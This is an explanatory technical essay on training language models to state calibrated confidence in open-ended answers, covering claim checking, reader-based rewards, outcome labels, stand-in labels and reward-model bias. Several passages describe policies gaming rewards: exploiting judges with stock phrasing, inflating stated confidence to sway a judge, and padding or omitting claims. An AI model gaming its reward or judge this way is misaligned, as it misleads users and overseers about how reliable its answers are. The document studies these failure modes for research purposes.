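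Other parts of a response, such as the claim that Byrne's impact was "profound", have no fact to match. The missing facts matter more in advice. Someone might ask whether their 78-year-old mother, who has an irregular heartbeat and keeps falling, should stay on her blood thinner. A trainer could look up how much the drug lowers the risk of a stroke. But the right choice also depends on how the mother weighs that benefit against the danger of bleeding after a fall, and two competent doctors might disagree about it. There is a fact about whether she will have a stroke, but nobody will know it for years.

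Even where an expert could settle every claim, the expert would have to check every rollout. A single pass over RLCR's 20,000 HotpotQA questions, at 32 rollouts each, produces 640,000 responses. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one expert more than 50 years of full-time work.

### Checking a response claim by claim

The most developed way to manufacture labels is to divide the response into small pieces and check each one against sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, had the policy write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A checking model receives the sentence together with evidence, such as a Wikipedia page or the top ten search results, and returns a factuality score f, also from 0 to 10. After dividing both numbers by ten, the trainer computes for each sentence

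f · log q + (1 − f) · log(1 − q)

and averages the rescaled results over the response. This is the logarithmic rule from *Rewarding Doubt*, except that the label can now be a fraction. The expression is highest at q = f, so if the checker gives 0.5 to the sentence about Ferrari and McLaren, the best confidence to state is 0.5. The number has then changed its meaning slightly. It says how much of the sentence is true, whereas a 50% confidence in a trivia answer says how likely the whole answer is to be true.

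Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on entities that users had mentioned in conversations with chatbots, using two training methods with different labelling costs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Here both responses contained the same sentences, but the better one used the checker's scores as its confidences and the worse one used other, random numbers. The researchers could prepare these pairs in advance, so they could afford GPT-4o as the checker. GRPO needs labels for new rollouts throughout training, and they judged GPT-4o "prohibitively expensive" for that, so they used a copy of the policy as the checker instead.

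On 183 biographies from a separate dataset, the Brier score fell from 0.21 for the original model, when prompted for its confidence, to 0.10 after GRPO and 0.09 after DPO. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality rose from 0.01 to 0.69 after GRPO and 0.67 after DPO. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the checker in the DPO pipeline with a frozen copy of the model, the results were only slightly worse. Checking a sentence against a page of evidence is much easier than recalling the fact, which probably explains why an 8-billion-parameter model was good enough.

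When the reward is averaged over sentences, a policy can raise it by leaving out everything it is unsure of, because a policy that states its confidence correctly gets the highest reward for sentences that are obviously true or obviously false. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness and report that length and factual accuracy held steady. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained only to avoid unsupported sentences, and its responses became much shorter within a few steps. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that a model can also score well with sentences that are copied from the source or contain no information, so the paper counts both kinds separately.

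Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, went down to the level of single claims. Their policy lists the claims it wants to make, each with a confidence, and an automatic checker called VeriScore searches the web and marks each claim as supported or not. They first tried the obvious extension of RLCR, which adds up, over all claims in the response,

z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε

where z is the claim's label and ε a fixed charge per claim that discourages long lists. It failed. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

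Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as training made more of the claims correct, the policy could collect most of the reward by giving high confidence everywhere. Second, GRPO compares whole rollouts, which contain different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which rollout had more true claims and obscured the effect of well-chosen confidences. RLCR suffers less from this because a trivia answer has one claim and one confidence. The formula also rewards padding. When ε is 0.6, the value in their main experiments, a claim that is certainly false still receives 0.4 if the policy gives it a confidence of 0.

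Their solution, CURE, trains the confidences and the claims in separate stages. First, a larger Llama model rewrites the confidences in a rollout to fit the checker's verdicts, and DPO teaches the policy to prefer the corrected version. Then GRPO trains only the text of the claims. In that stage, each claim receives a reward of z − 0.6, so including it raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This applies Kalai and colleagues' abstention threshold to each claim instead of the whole answer.

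| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FactBench | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 16 rollouts per prompt | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Confidences trained with DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then claims trained with GRPO | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The staged training improved the ranking of claims, as measured by AUROC, which Liu and Wang consider the most informative of these measures, but it hardly improved the confidence levels. Giving every claim a confidence of 84% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.13, clearly better than any row in the table. On biographies, CURE raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its calibration error was 0.189, compared with 0.124 for confidences computed from the original model's token probabilities. These calibration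 results are much weaker than RLCR's error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, even though every claim had a label.

Luo and colleagues label each step of a model's reasoning once, instead of checking rollouts during training. They mark a step as reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that a web search supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate these examples. This raised Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score from 65.6 to 69.1, while reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward gave 65.2. The result shows that claim labels are useful, but not that a proper score could have used them as well, because the method contains no calibration reward.

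Checking claims against sources leaves much unlabelled. The label "unsupported" covers both false claims and claims that nobody has written down, and the second kind is common for obscure people. A biography that omits the most important event of a person's life can pass every check. In the answer about the blood thinner, each sentence could match the medical literature while the recommendation is wrong for this patient. Zhang and colleagues restricted LoVeC to factuality partly because factuality can be assessed more objectively than qualities such as creativity or coherence.

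A related shortcut works when the user supplies a document, such as one to summarize. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge to reward long responses for following the instructions and staying faithful to the document. The judge can mark a sentence as faithful even if the document is wrong, so a confidence trained on these labels would measure agreement with the document.

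### Scoring what a reader concludes

In 2024, Band and colleagues found a way to train the confidence a model expresses in long texts without checking each claim. They start with a trivia question with a known answer and have another language model turn it into an open-ended request, such as "Write a paragraph about [topic]." The model being trained writes the paragraph without seeing the answer. A reader then receives the paragraph and the original question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

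Suppose the question asks for a band, and the paragraph leads the reader to assign 90% to Alt-J and 5% to Blur. The reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 if Alt-J is right and log 0.05 = −3.0 if Blur is right. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, the average reward is highest when the paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. The policy can convey them with percentages, with phrases such as "I am fairly sure", or by naming several candidates, and no program has to find a number in the text and match it to a claim.

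Human readers would be too slow for this, so Band and colleagues trained two models to stand in for them. One lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and the other assigns each a probability. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also taught Llama 2 7B to hedge. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had Claude 2 summarize them and state a confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

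The researchers compared the calibrated model with one trained by reinforcement learning to answer the same TriviaQA questions correctly. Readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs made forecasts that had much lower calibration error and were at least as accurate. This held for crowdworkers as well as simulated readers, so the policy had not merely learned to exploit the simulated ones. However, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which is hard to do and would be an odd thing to ask of a doctor. Their definition of calibration also depends on the reader. If one person takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% and another 90%, the same paragraph can be calibrated for the first and overconfident for the second.

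This method still needs a correctness label, but only for the question. One stored answer can score any number of different paragraphs, which deals with the problem of many acceptable responses. But each paragraph is labeled for only one fact. If the question is where Byrne was born, statements about McLaren don't affect the reward. The policy has to be careful throughout only because it writes the paragraph without access to the question. Content that no question bank covers, such as how much weight a patient should give to a stroke or a fall, never affects the reward.

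### Waiting for the outcome

Claims about the future can be labeled once the outcome is known. Training then works as it does for trivia, except that the reward has to wait for the outcome. Tan and colleagues mention event forecasting as a use of stated confidence, citing 2025 work by Turtel and colleagues. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 forecasting questions a day. The system stores each forecast along with the text that led to it, and when the event resolves, it looks up the outcome, computes the reward and updates the policy. The paper reports that this training improved the model's predictions over time.

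Outcomes make good labels for a proper scoring rule because the rule doesn't require that anyone could have known the answer at the time. They are also hard to dispute, since they don't depend on a checker's opinion or on what the web contains.

The delay limits which questions are practical. Before an outcome arrives, the policy may change so much that it would no longer write anything like the stored rollout. A delay of a day is manageable, but five years is longer than most models remain in use. Trainers can avoid the wait by using events that are already over but too recent for the model to have read about. This helps with elections and share prices but does little for a question about one particular patient, whose case was never in a public record.

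Advice still lacks a correctness label after the outcome is known. If the mother stays on her blood thinner and has no stroke, a trainer can label a forecast of no stroke as correct, but not the advice to stay on the drug, because nobody observes what would have happened if she had stopped. To label the advice, the trainer would have to compare many similar patients who made different choices, which amounts to running a medical study.

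### Training on short answers and relying on transfer

A developer could instead train the model's confidence only on questions with answer keys and hope that its calibration carries over to open-ended text. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets: two of trivia and factual questions, two of mathematics, one of common-sense questions and one of graduate-level science.

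| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (no training) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR clearly helped calibration on the new datasets, where ordinary RLVR made it worse than before training. But RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 on these datasets, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA, which is too high for a user to trust the stated percentages as accurate.

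The ranking, by contrast, carried over almost completely, with an AUROC only 0.01 lower than on HotpotQA. This makes sense if the model has learned to detect signs of error, such as a gap in its reasoning, that mean much the same thing across tasks. Turning those signs into a percentage also depends on how often answers with them are wrong, which differs between trivia and algebra. *TRACE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different technique, which estimates confidence from the probabilities a model produces while writing. On unfamiliar tasks, its features worked better for ranking than as calibrated probabilities, and the paper recommends keeping a small labelled sample from each new task to recalibrate them.

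Training by imitation has similar limits. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidences that matched their measured accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains were smaller on questions outside the training data about medicine, law and common misconceptions. They also depended on how the researchers asked for the confidence. A model trained to put a number on one answer did not reliably get better at judging which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, although both tasks seem to require the same self-knowledge.

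All of these tests used short answers that a program or a grader can check. They show what happens when the subject changes, but not when the answer becomes a page of prose. The word "open-ended" in a paper's results can be misleading. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) has a section on "open-ended" question answering in which the models train on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and are tested on another, TriviaQA. These questions are open-ended only in that they offer no list of options.

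Yang and colleagues come closer to a real test. Each long question in their benchmark lists the facts the answer must include, such as a film's director, running time and awards. Each fact has a stored answer and a separate short question. They tried training models to express uncertainty on the short questions, the long ones, or a mixture. Training on long answers improved short ones, "but not vice versa". LoVeC also did well on TriviaQA after training only on long texts. If this asymmetry holds for calibration rewards, developers who train on short answers because those have labels are relying on the weaker direction of transfer. However, the models in the benchmark learned to use phrases such as "I am not sure" and were not trained with a proper scoring rule.

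The most encouraging result comes from Band and colleagues, who trained a model to write calibrated paragraphs only on trivia topics, then asked it for biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia. The confidences it attached to individual claims were reasonably well calibrated throughout the text. But its training had already included hedging in full paragraphs. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a corresponding test of RLCR, in which a model is trained on short answers and its confidence is then measured for each claim in a long response.

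Even that experiment could cover only part of what people ask for, because measuring calibration requires the same labels as training it. Before scoring the biographies, Band and colleagues had Claude 2 split them into claims and discard the subjective ones. Claude 2 would probably have discarded a statement like "I am certain that Rory Byrne has had a profound impact", so their calibration error doesn't measure whether the model's certainty in it was justified.

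## What the model learns when the label is replaced

When nobody can say whether a rollout is correct, the trainer can still compute the RLCR reward by putting another verdict in the place of the correctness label. The verdict might be a judge model's pass or fail, or whether a second sample from the policy gives the same answer. Call it the stand-in label and write it z, with 1 for "marked right" and 0 for "marked wrong". The reward is now

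R = z − (q − z)² = 2qz − q²

(The two forms are equal because z² = z when z is 0 or 1.) Consider a group of answers that the policy cannot tell apart. Suppose a fraction p of them are right, and the stand-in marks a fraction r of them right. The average reward is

2qr − q² = r² − (q − r)²

This expected reward is the earlier RLCR result with r in place of p. It is highest at q = r, so the policy learns to state the probability that the stand-in will approve its answer. Every proper scoring rule has this effect, because its expected reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true probability of whatever the label records.

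The stated confidence differs from the true probability of being correct by r − p. An answer given with confidence q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so stating r instead of p adds (r − p)². If a judge passes 70% of a group of answers and only 40% are right, the policy learns to say 70%, and its expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.33. A trainer who measured calibration against the judge's verdicts would not notice, because the model is perfectly calibrated to those verdicts. Tan and colleagues list a milder form of this problem among the limitations of their work, noting that marking errors may carry over into the confidence even with answer keys.

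The substitute label does not have to be right about individual answers. Suppose 60% of the answers are right and the trainer labels each one by tossing a coin that lands on "right" 60% of the time. Only 52% of the labels would match the truth, but a proper scoring rule would still teach the model to report 60% confidence. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes *proxy scoring rules*, which rely on this. They score human forecasters against a substitute built from the group's own forecasts, and they work if the substitute is unbiased, meaning that r = p.

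A stand-in that mislabels only a small share of each kind of answer can't do much harm either, because the gap between r and p is never larger than that share. A low overall error rate isn't enough, because a judge that errs on 5% of answers overall could be wrong about every answer on a topic that makes up 5% of the data.

### Errors at a fixed, known rate

Suppose the stand-in marks wrong answers right 20% of the time and right answers wrong 10% of the time, regardless of what the answers say. Then

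r = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

| True probability p | Confidence learned r | Error r − p | Added Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | +0.17 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.005 |

The noise narrows the range of the confidences, making them too high when p is below two thirds and too low when p is above it. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a similar effect when forecasts are scored against noisy measurements, where the scoring rule favours forecasts that are too spread out.

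This distortion is easy to correct. Because r rises with p, ranking the answers by r gives the same order as ranking them by p. Anyone who knows the two error rates can also recover the true probability as p = (r − 0.2)/0.7, which converts a stated 55% to 50%.

The trainer can also correct the reward. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to adjust any proper scoring rule so that its average under the noisy label equals its average under the true one. In the RLCR reward, written as 2qz − q², this means replacing z with (z − 0.2)/0.7. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is then 1.25 for an answer marked right and −1.32 for one marked wrong. A right answer is marked right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 0.99, the same as RLCR gives with the true label.

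This correction widens the spread of rewards, which makes training noisier. It divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so the spread grows without limit as that sum approaches 1. When the sum is 1, the stand-in approves right and wrong answers equally often and carries no information. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* gives another correction, which applies the error rates to the forecast before scoring it. Here the trainer would score 0.2 + 0.7q against the uncorrected verdict, which keeps the rewards in their usual range.

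Fixed noise is less of a problem when the reward covers correctness alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) shows that the average noisy reward is then a linear function of the true average reward, p. With the error rates above, it is 0.2 + 0.7p, so the policy that maximizes it also maximizes accuracy. The noise weakens the training signal but doesn't change which policy is best, as it can when the reward includes a calibration term.

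Real graders' error rates vary. Cai and colleagues tested a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of right answers in unusual formats. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on these verdicts lowered its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. Two corrections derived for fixed error rates raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, so they can help even when error rates vary.

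That experiment did not train confidence, but the same error rates would do more damage in confidence training. An answer that is certain to be right but has an unusual format has r = 0.55, while an answer in a standard format with an even chance of being right has r = 0.575. The policy would learn to state less confidence in the first answer, so even the ranking of answers by confidence would be wrong.

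The error rates also have to be estimated. Cai and colleagues estimated how often their rule-based checker rejected right answers by sending a random sample of its rejections to a second, small language model, whose verdicts they treated as correct.

### When the policy can influence the stand-in

A policy that states r, the probability that the label marks its answer correct, receives an average reward of r². With true labels, r equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the policy can increase its reward only by giving better answers. Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR creates this incentive. With a substitute label, anything that raises r increases the reward, whether or not p also rises.

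Suppose the policy can give a plain answer that is right 60% of the time and passes the judge 60% of the time, or a more impressive one that is right 50% of the time but passes the judge 90% of the time. The plain answer earns an average reward of 0.36 and the impressive one 0.81, so training favours the impressive answer with a stated confidence of 90%. Under true labels, the same answer and stated confidence would earn 0.09 on average.

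Cai and colleagues cite measurements in which language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 29.6% when trained with rewards from a small judge model and 41.1% with rewards from a rule-based checker. The policy may have learned to exploit the judge, but the gap could also have arisen simply because the judge made many mistakes.

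The calibration term without a correctness bonus has a different flaw. It rewards the policy for making the verdict predictable, because its best average value, −r(1 − r), is lowest at r = 0.5 and highest at r = 0 or 1. With true labels, r = 0 is the easier of the two to reach. Damani and colleagues' model collapsed to that end, and so did Tan and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all four datasets, with either the Brier or the logarithmic score. With a substitute label, r = 1 may be just as easy to reach. For example, if the verdict records whether two samples agree, a policy can reach r = 1 by always giving the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

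People who are paid for agreement face the same temptation. In peer prediction, a family of schemes for rewarding judgements that nobody can check, each person's score depends on how their report compares with other people's. Telling the truth is the best strategy if everyone else does, but the schemes also have stable outcomes in which people misreport. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which groups settled on untruthful outcomes more often than on the truthful one.

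One way to limit the damage is to hold the answer fixed and train only the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with true labels. The policy then can't increase its reward by choosing answers that the judge rates highly, and only the error r − p remains.

This works only if the confidence doesn't affect the verdict. The theory of scoring rules has usually assumed that forecasts don't affect the outcome, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds this assumption stated explicitly as early as 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest.

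In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. On the example's response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true at exactly the stated rate. Yet the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%. It raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6%, for an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for each of the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%.

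A judge that reads the written confidence along with the answer creates the same situation. Suppose its pass rate rises linearly from 40% for answers marked "0%" to 70% for answers marked "100%", so that r = 0.4 + 0.3q. The average RLCR reward is then 0.8q − 0.4q², which is highest at q = 1. The policy learns to state 100% confidence, although the judge passes only 70% of the answers marked that way. A trainer can prevent this by deleting the confidence before the judge reads the response.

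Researchers have also designed scoring rules for forecasts that influence outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules make the best report almost honest when there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, but that no rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes. In language-model training, such rules might bring the stated confidence back to r, but they would not stop the policy from raising r through its choice of answer.

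### Two worlds with the same outputs

Any substitute for the correctness label that is built from the model's outputs is limited in what it can do, even if it combines all the information in those outputs.

According to every surviving document, a small bridge opened in 1871. That date may be right, or the bridge may have opened in 1874 and a clerk miscopied the date, which everyone later repeated. The documents are the same in both cases, so a model trained on them has the same parameters and gives the same answers, with the same token probabilities and the same rate of agreement between samples. Any confidence computed from these outputs is therefore also the same, even though "1871" is right in only one case. If a right answer is scored as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, that confidence is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

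The argument also applies to groups of questions. If a model gives identical outputs in two possible worlds, but 90% of its answers are right in one and 30% in the other, any accuracy estimate based only on those outputs is off by at least 30 percentage points in one of the two. A method that uses no labels therefore has to assume something about how outputs relate to facts.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data works in every scenario, even with labels for all the familiar data, because the same observations can fit different error rates. Methods that succeed do so under stated assumptions. For example, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) estimates each classifier's error rates from only a table of predictions, under three assumptions.

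Looking inside the network does not remove the problem. Contrast-consistent search trains a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activations. It trains the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with neither close to 0.5. The method's inventors hoped that little besides the model's knowledge would fit this pattern. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits it perfectly. A probe that swaps true and false fits just as well, so the inventors used accuracy measured against labels to decide whether a high probability meant "true" or "false".

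The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They appended the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and applied several label-free methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The methods identified positive and negative reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to chance level, 50%, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, and the methods predicted her opinion.

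Supporters of training without outside labels accept the limit for calibration. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency, a term they use broadly for coherence between a model's responses to related inputs. For example, a model's answer should not change because the user hints at a preferred one. A trainer can often check for this coherence without knowing the right answer.

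For calibration, Pres and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RLCR, propose asking the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, sampling several answers, and using a proper scoring rule to score the stated probability against the share of correct samples. They add that the correctness of each sample "cannot be computed by the LM itself" and has to come from outside the model. They also concede that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives.

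### How often the assumptions hold

Arguably, a world full of consistent falsehoods is mostly hypothetical. Models learn from text in which many independent writers describe the same facts, and these writers often make different mistakes. If so, agreement is usually a sign of truth, though no proof guarantees it.

The label-free methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested worked well on ordinary prompts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applied another label-free method to three common language datasets and to guessing bloggers' gender from their writing. Prompting with weak human labels did not draw out everything the pretrained model could do on the gender task.

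The same paper also includes a task designed to make its method fail. The researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better of two poems. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem. A label-free method can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but truth is not always the most prominent one.

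*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this on datasets with a competing feature. All the methods lost accuracy when that feature was highly prominent. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, was more of a distraction than punctuation or grammatical tense. When the researchers asked for labels of whether comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness.

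So the reply is reasonable for questions on which independent sources mostly agree and nothing else pushes the model toward a different answer. These questions are hard to identify because a widely repeated misconception produces the same steady agreement as a well-known fact, and a user's hint can shift every sampled answer in the same direction. A sample of similar questions with known answers, where available, can show whether the assumption holds for that kind of question.

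### Ranking, probability and optimization

How closely r has to follow p depends on what the developer wants to do with the stand-in.

The weakest demand on a model's confidence is that it rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, which requires only that r rise with p. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a doctor needs only this ranking, so it doesn't matter whether the confidences in that tenth are around 30% or 60%.

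Giving the right probability is harder, because r must equal p or the developer must know how to convert one into the other, as with the fixed error rates above. The right probability matters when someone acts on the number itself, for example by weighing a 10% risk of error against the cost of a second opinion.

A stand-in used as a reward must also remain valid as training changes the policy. Training shifts the policy toward answers with a high r, so r has to keep matching p on answers that the original policy rarely or never wrote. For example, a judge that accepts wrong answers with a certain opening phrase might rank answers well, and even give accurate probabilities, as long as few answers use the phrase. Once the policy uses the phrase all the time, the judge's rankings and probabilities are no longer accurate.

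Developers can test a stand-in's ranking and probabilities on a fixed set of expert-marked answers. To test whether it stays valid under optimization, they need newly marked answers from the trained policy. A good AUROC or calibration error on a fixed model therefore supports using the stand-in to sort answers or display a percentage, but is only weak evidence that it would work as a reward.

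## Reward-model scores as the stand-in label

A developer who trains with RLHF already has a model that can score any response to any prompt, so its score is the easiest stand-in label to get for open-ended text. This works only if a higher stated confidence raises the scores of good answers but not bad ones, and the usual reward models don't meet this condition.

### Higher scores for higher numbers

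In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, a test set of about 3,000 pairs of responses in which one response counts as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, along with an instruction explaining the 0-to-10 scale. High confidences were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. The table shows how often one reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored the first option higher than the second.

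| Options compared | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better response: high confidence over low | 97% | 61% |
| Worse response: high confidence over low | 87% | 53% |
| Better response at low confidence over worse response at high | 41% | 89% |

When the responses included no confidence numbers, ArmoRM picked the better one 92% of the time. With the instruction in place, swapping the numbers made it pick the worse response more than half the time.

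All fifteen models that Leng and colleagues tested as reward models had this bias when given the instruction. Without it, the bias was weaker, and two models favoured low numbers on some responses. But a developer who wants the policy to state its confidence will usually include such an instruction.

Policies trained with RLHF also state higher confidence. Leng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B and Tulu-2-7B before and after preference training on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence levels, while the later ones mostly stayed near the top of the scale.

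This fits the idea that reward models cause the overconfidence, but preference training changes many other things too. A more direct experiment was to keep the biased reward model and ask for a confidence in some of the training prompts. Calibration error was then higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of twelve tests on Llama3-8B, but in only six of twelve on Mistral-7B.

### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

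The first remedy from Leng and colleagues, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before the policy's training starts. They took about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve public preference datasets and made two copies of every response, one with a high confidence and one with a low one. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model R to minimize

−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

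where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low on preferred responses, and low above high on rejected ones. Ordinary PPO then uses the retrained reward model.

PPO-M thus treats the preferred response in each pair as correct. Leng and colleagues noted that in some mathematics pairs, both responses reach the same answer by different routes, so rewarding low confidence in the rejected one would be misleading. Where the datasets included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap between the two scores.

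Retraining removed much of the bias towards high confidence. Before retraining, the reward model for Llama3-8B favoured high confidence on 94% of rejected responses and 97% of preferred ones. Afterwards, it did so on 38% and 64% respectively. The retrained model therefore still favoured the wrong confidence level on more than a third of both rejected and preferred responses.

Even a perfectly trained PPO-M reward model would not make the policy calibrated. Suppose 60% of responses of a certain kind are preferred. The loss is then lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.6, which puts high confidence ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximizes this reward would always state a high confidence number for such responses, whether 51%, 60% or 99% of them were preferred. The training data also don't favor 7 over 10, because the numbers within each range were random.

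### PPO-C: comparing the score with a running average

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. When a response includes a confidence, the trainer removes it and has the reward model score the rest, which gives a score r̂. The trainer also keeps a running average Δ of recent scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean. With s as the stated confidence divided by ten, the reward is

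r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

In an earlier preprint with the same title, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler version. The trainer adds 0.5 · |r̂| · (s − 0.5) if r̂ is at or above the running average and subtracts it if r̂ is below.

A response that scores 2.0 might be above the running average early in training, when the average is 1.2, and below it later, when the policy has improved and the average is 2.6.

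| Stated confidence | Average 1.2, published | Average 1.2, preprint | Average 2.6, published | Average 2.6, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.48 | 2.40 |

PPO-C treats a response as correct if its reward-model score is above the recent average. The policy can therefore be rewarded for confidence in a response early in training and for doubting the same response later, although its truth hasn't changed. Fixing the threshold made calibration worse when Leng and colleagues tried it on Llama3-8B, with an error of 0.23 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.05 for the moving average.

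Another problem with the threshold is that reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Their training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, so a response can score above the average because of its prompt.

The published formula simplifies to Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so the confidence acts as the size of a bet that the response will beat the average, Δ. The policy does best by always choosing an extreme, stating 10 if it expects to score above Δ and 0 otherwise. A penalty based on the absolute difference between confidence and correctness has the same flaw. At a confidence of 0, the reward is Δ however bad the response is. If the weight in the formula were more than 2, a worse response would earn more than a better one at zero confidence.

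### Results on six datasets

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts, starting from versions that had learned only from example responses. Except in ordinary PPO, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. They tested the models on six datasets covering school mathematics, science, common sense, object counting, professional knowledge and common misconceptions. The table gives averages over all six, with the models reasoning before they answered.

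| Method | Llama3-8B accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mistral-7B accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary PPO | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 63% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| PPO, prompts ask for confidence | 64% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 64% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 63% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| PPO-C | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

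Both remedies lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. Ranking hardly improved, and on Llama3-8B it was no better than with ordinary PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Increasing the weight in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but lowered the Llama model's MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87.

The models' confidence also barely changed with the difficulty of the questions. When the PPO-C version of Llama3-8B had to answer without reasoning first, it got 91% of the science questions right, with a calibration error of 0.03. On school mathematics it got 10% right, with an error of 0.80. If almost all of the error is overconfidence, the model's stated confidence was about 90% on both tests.

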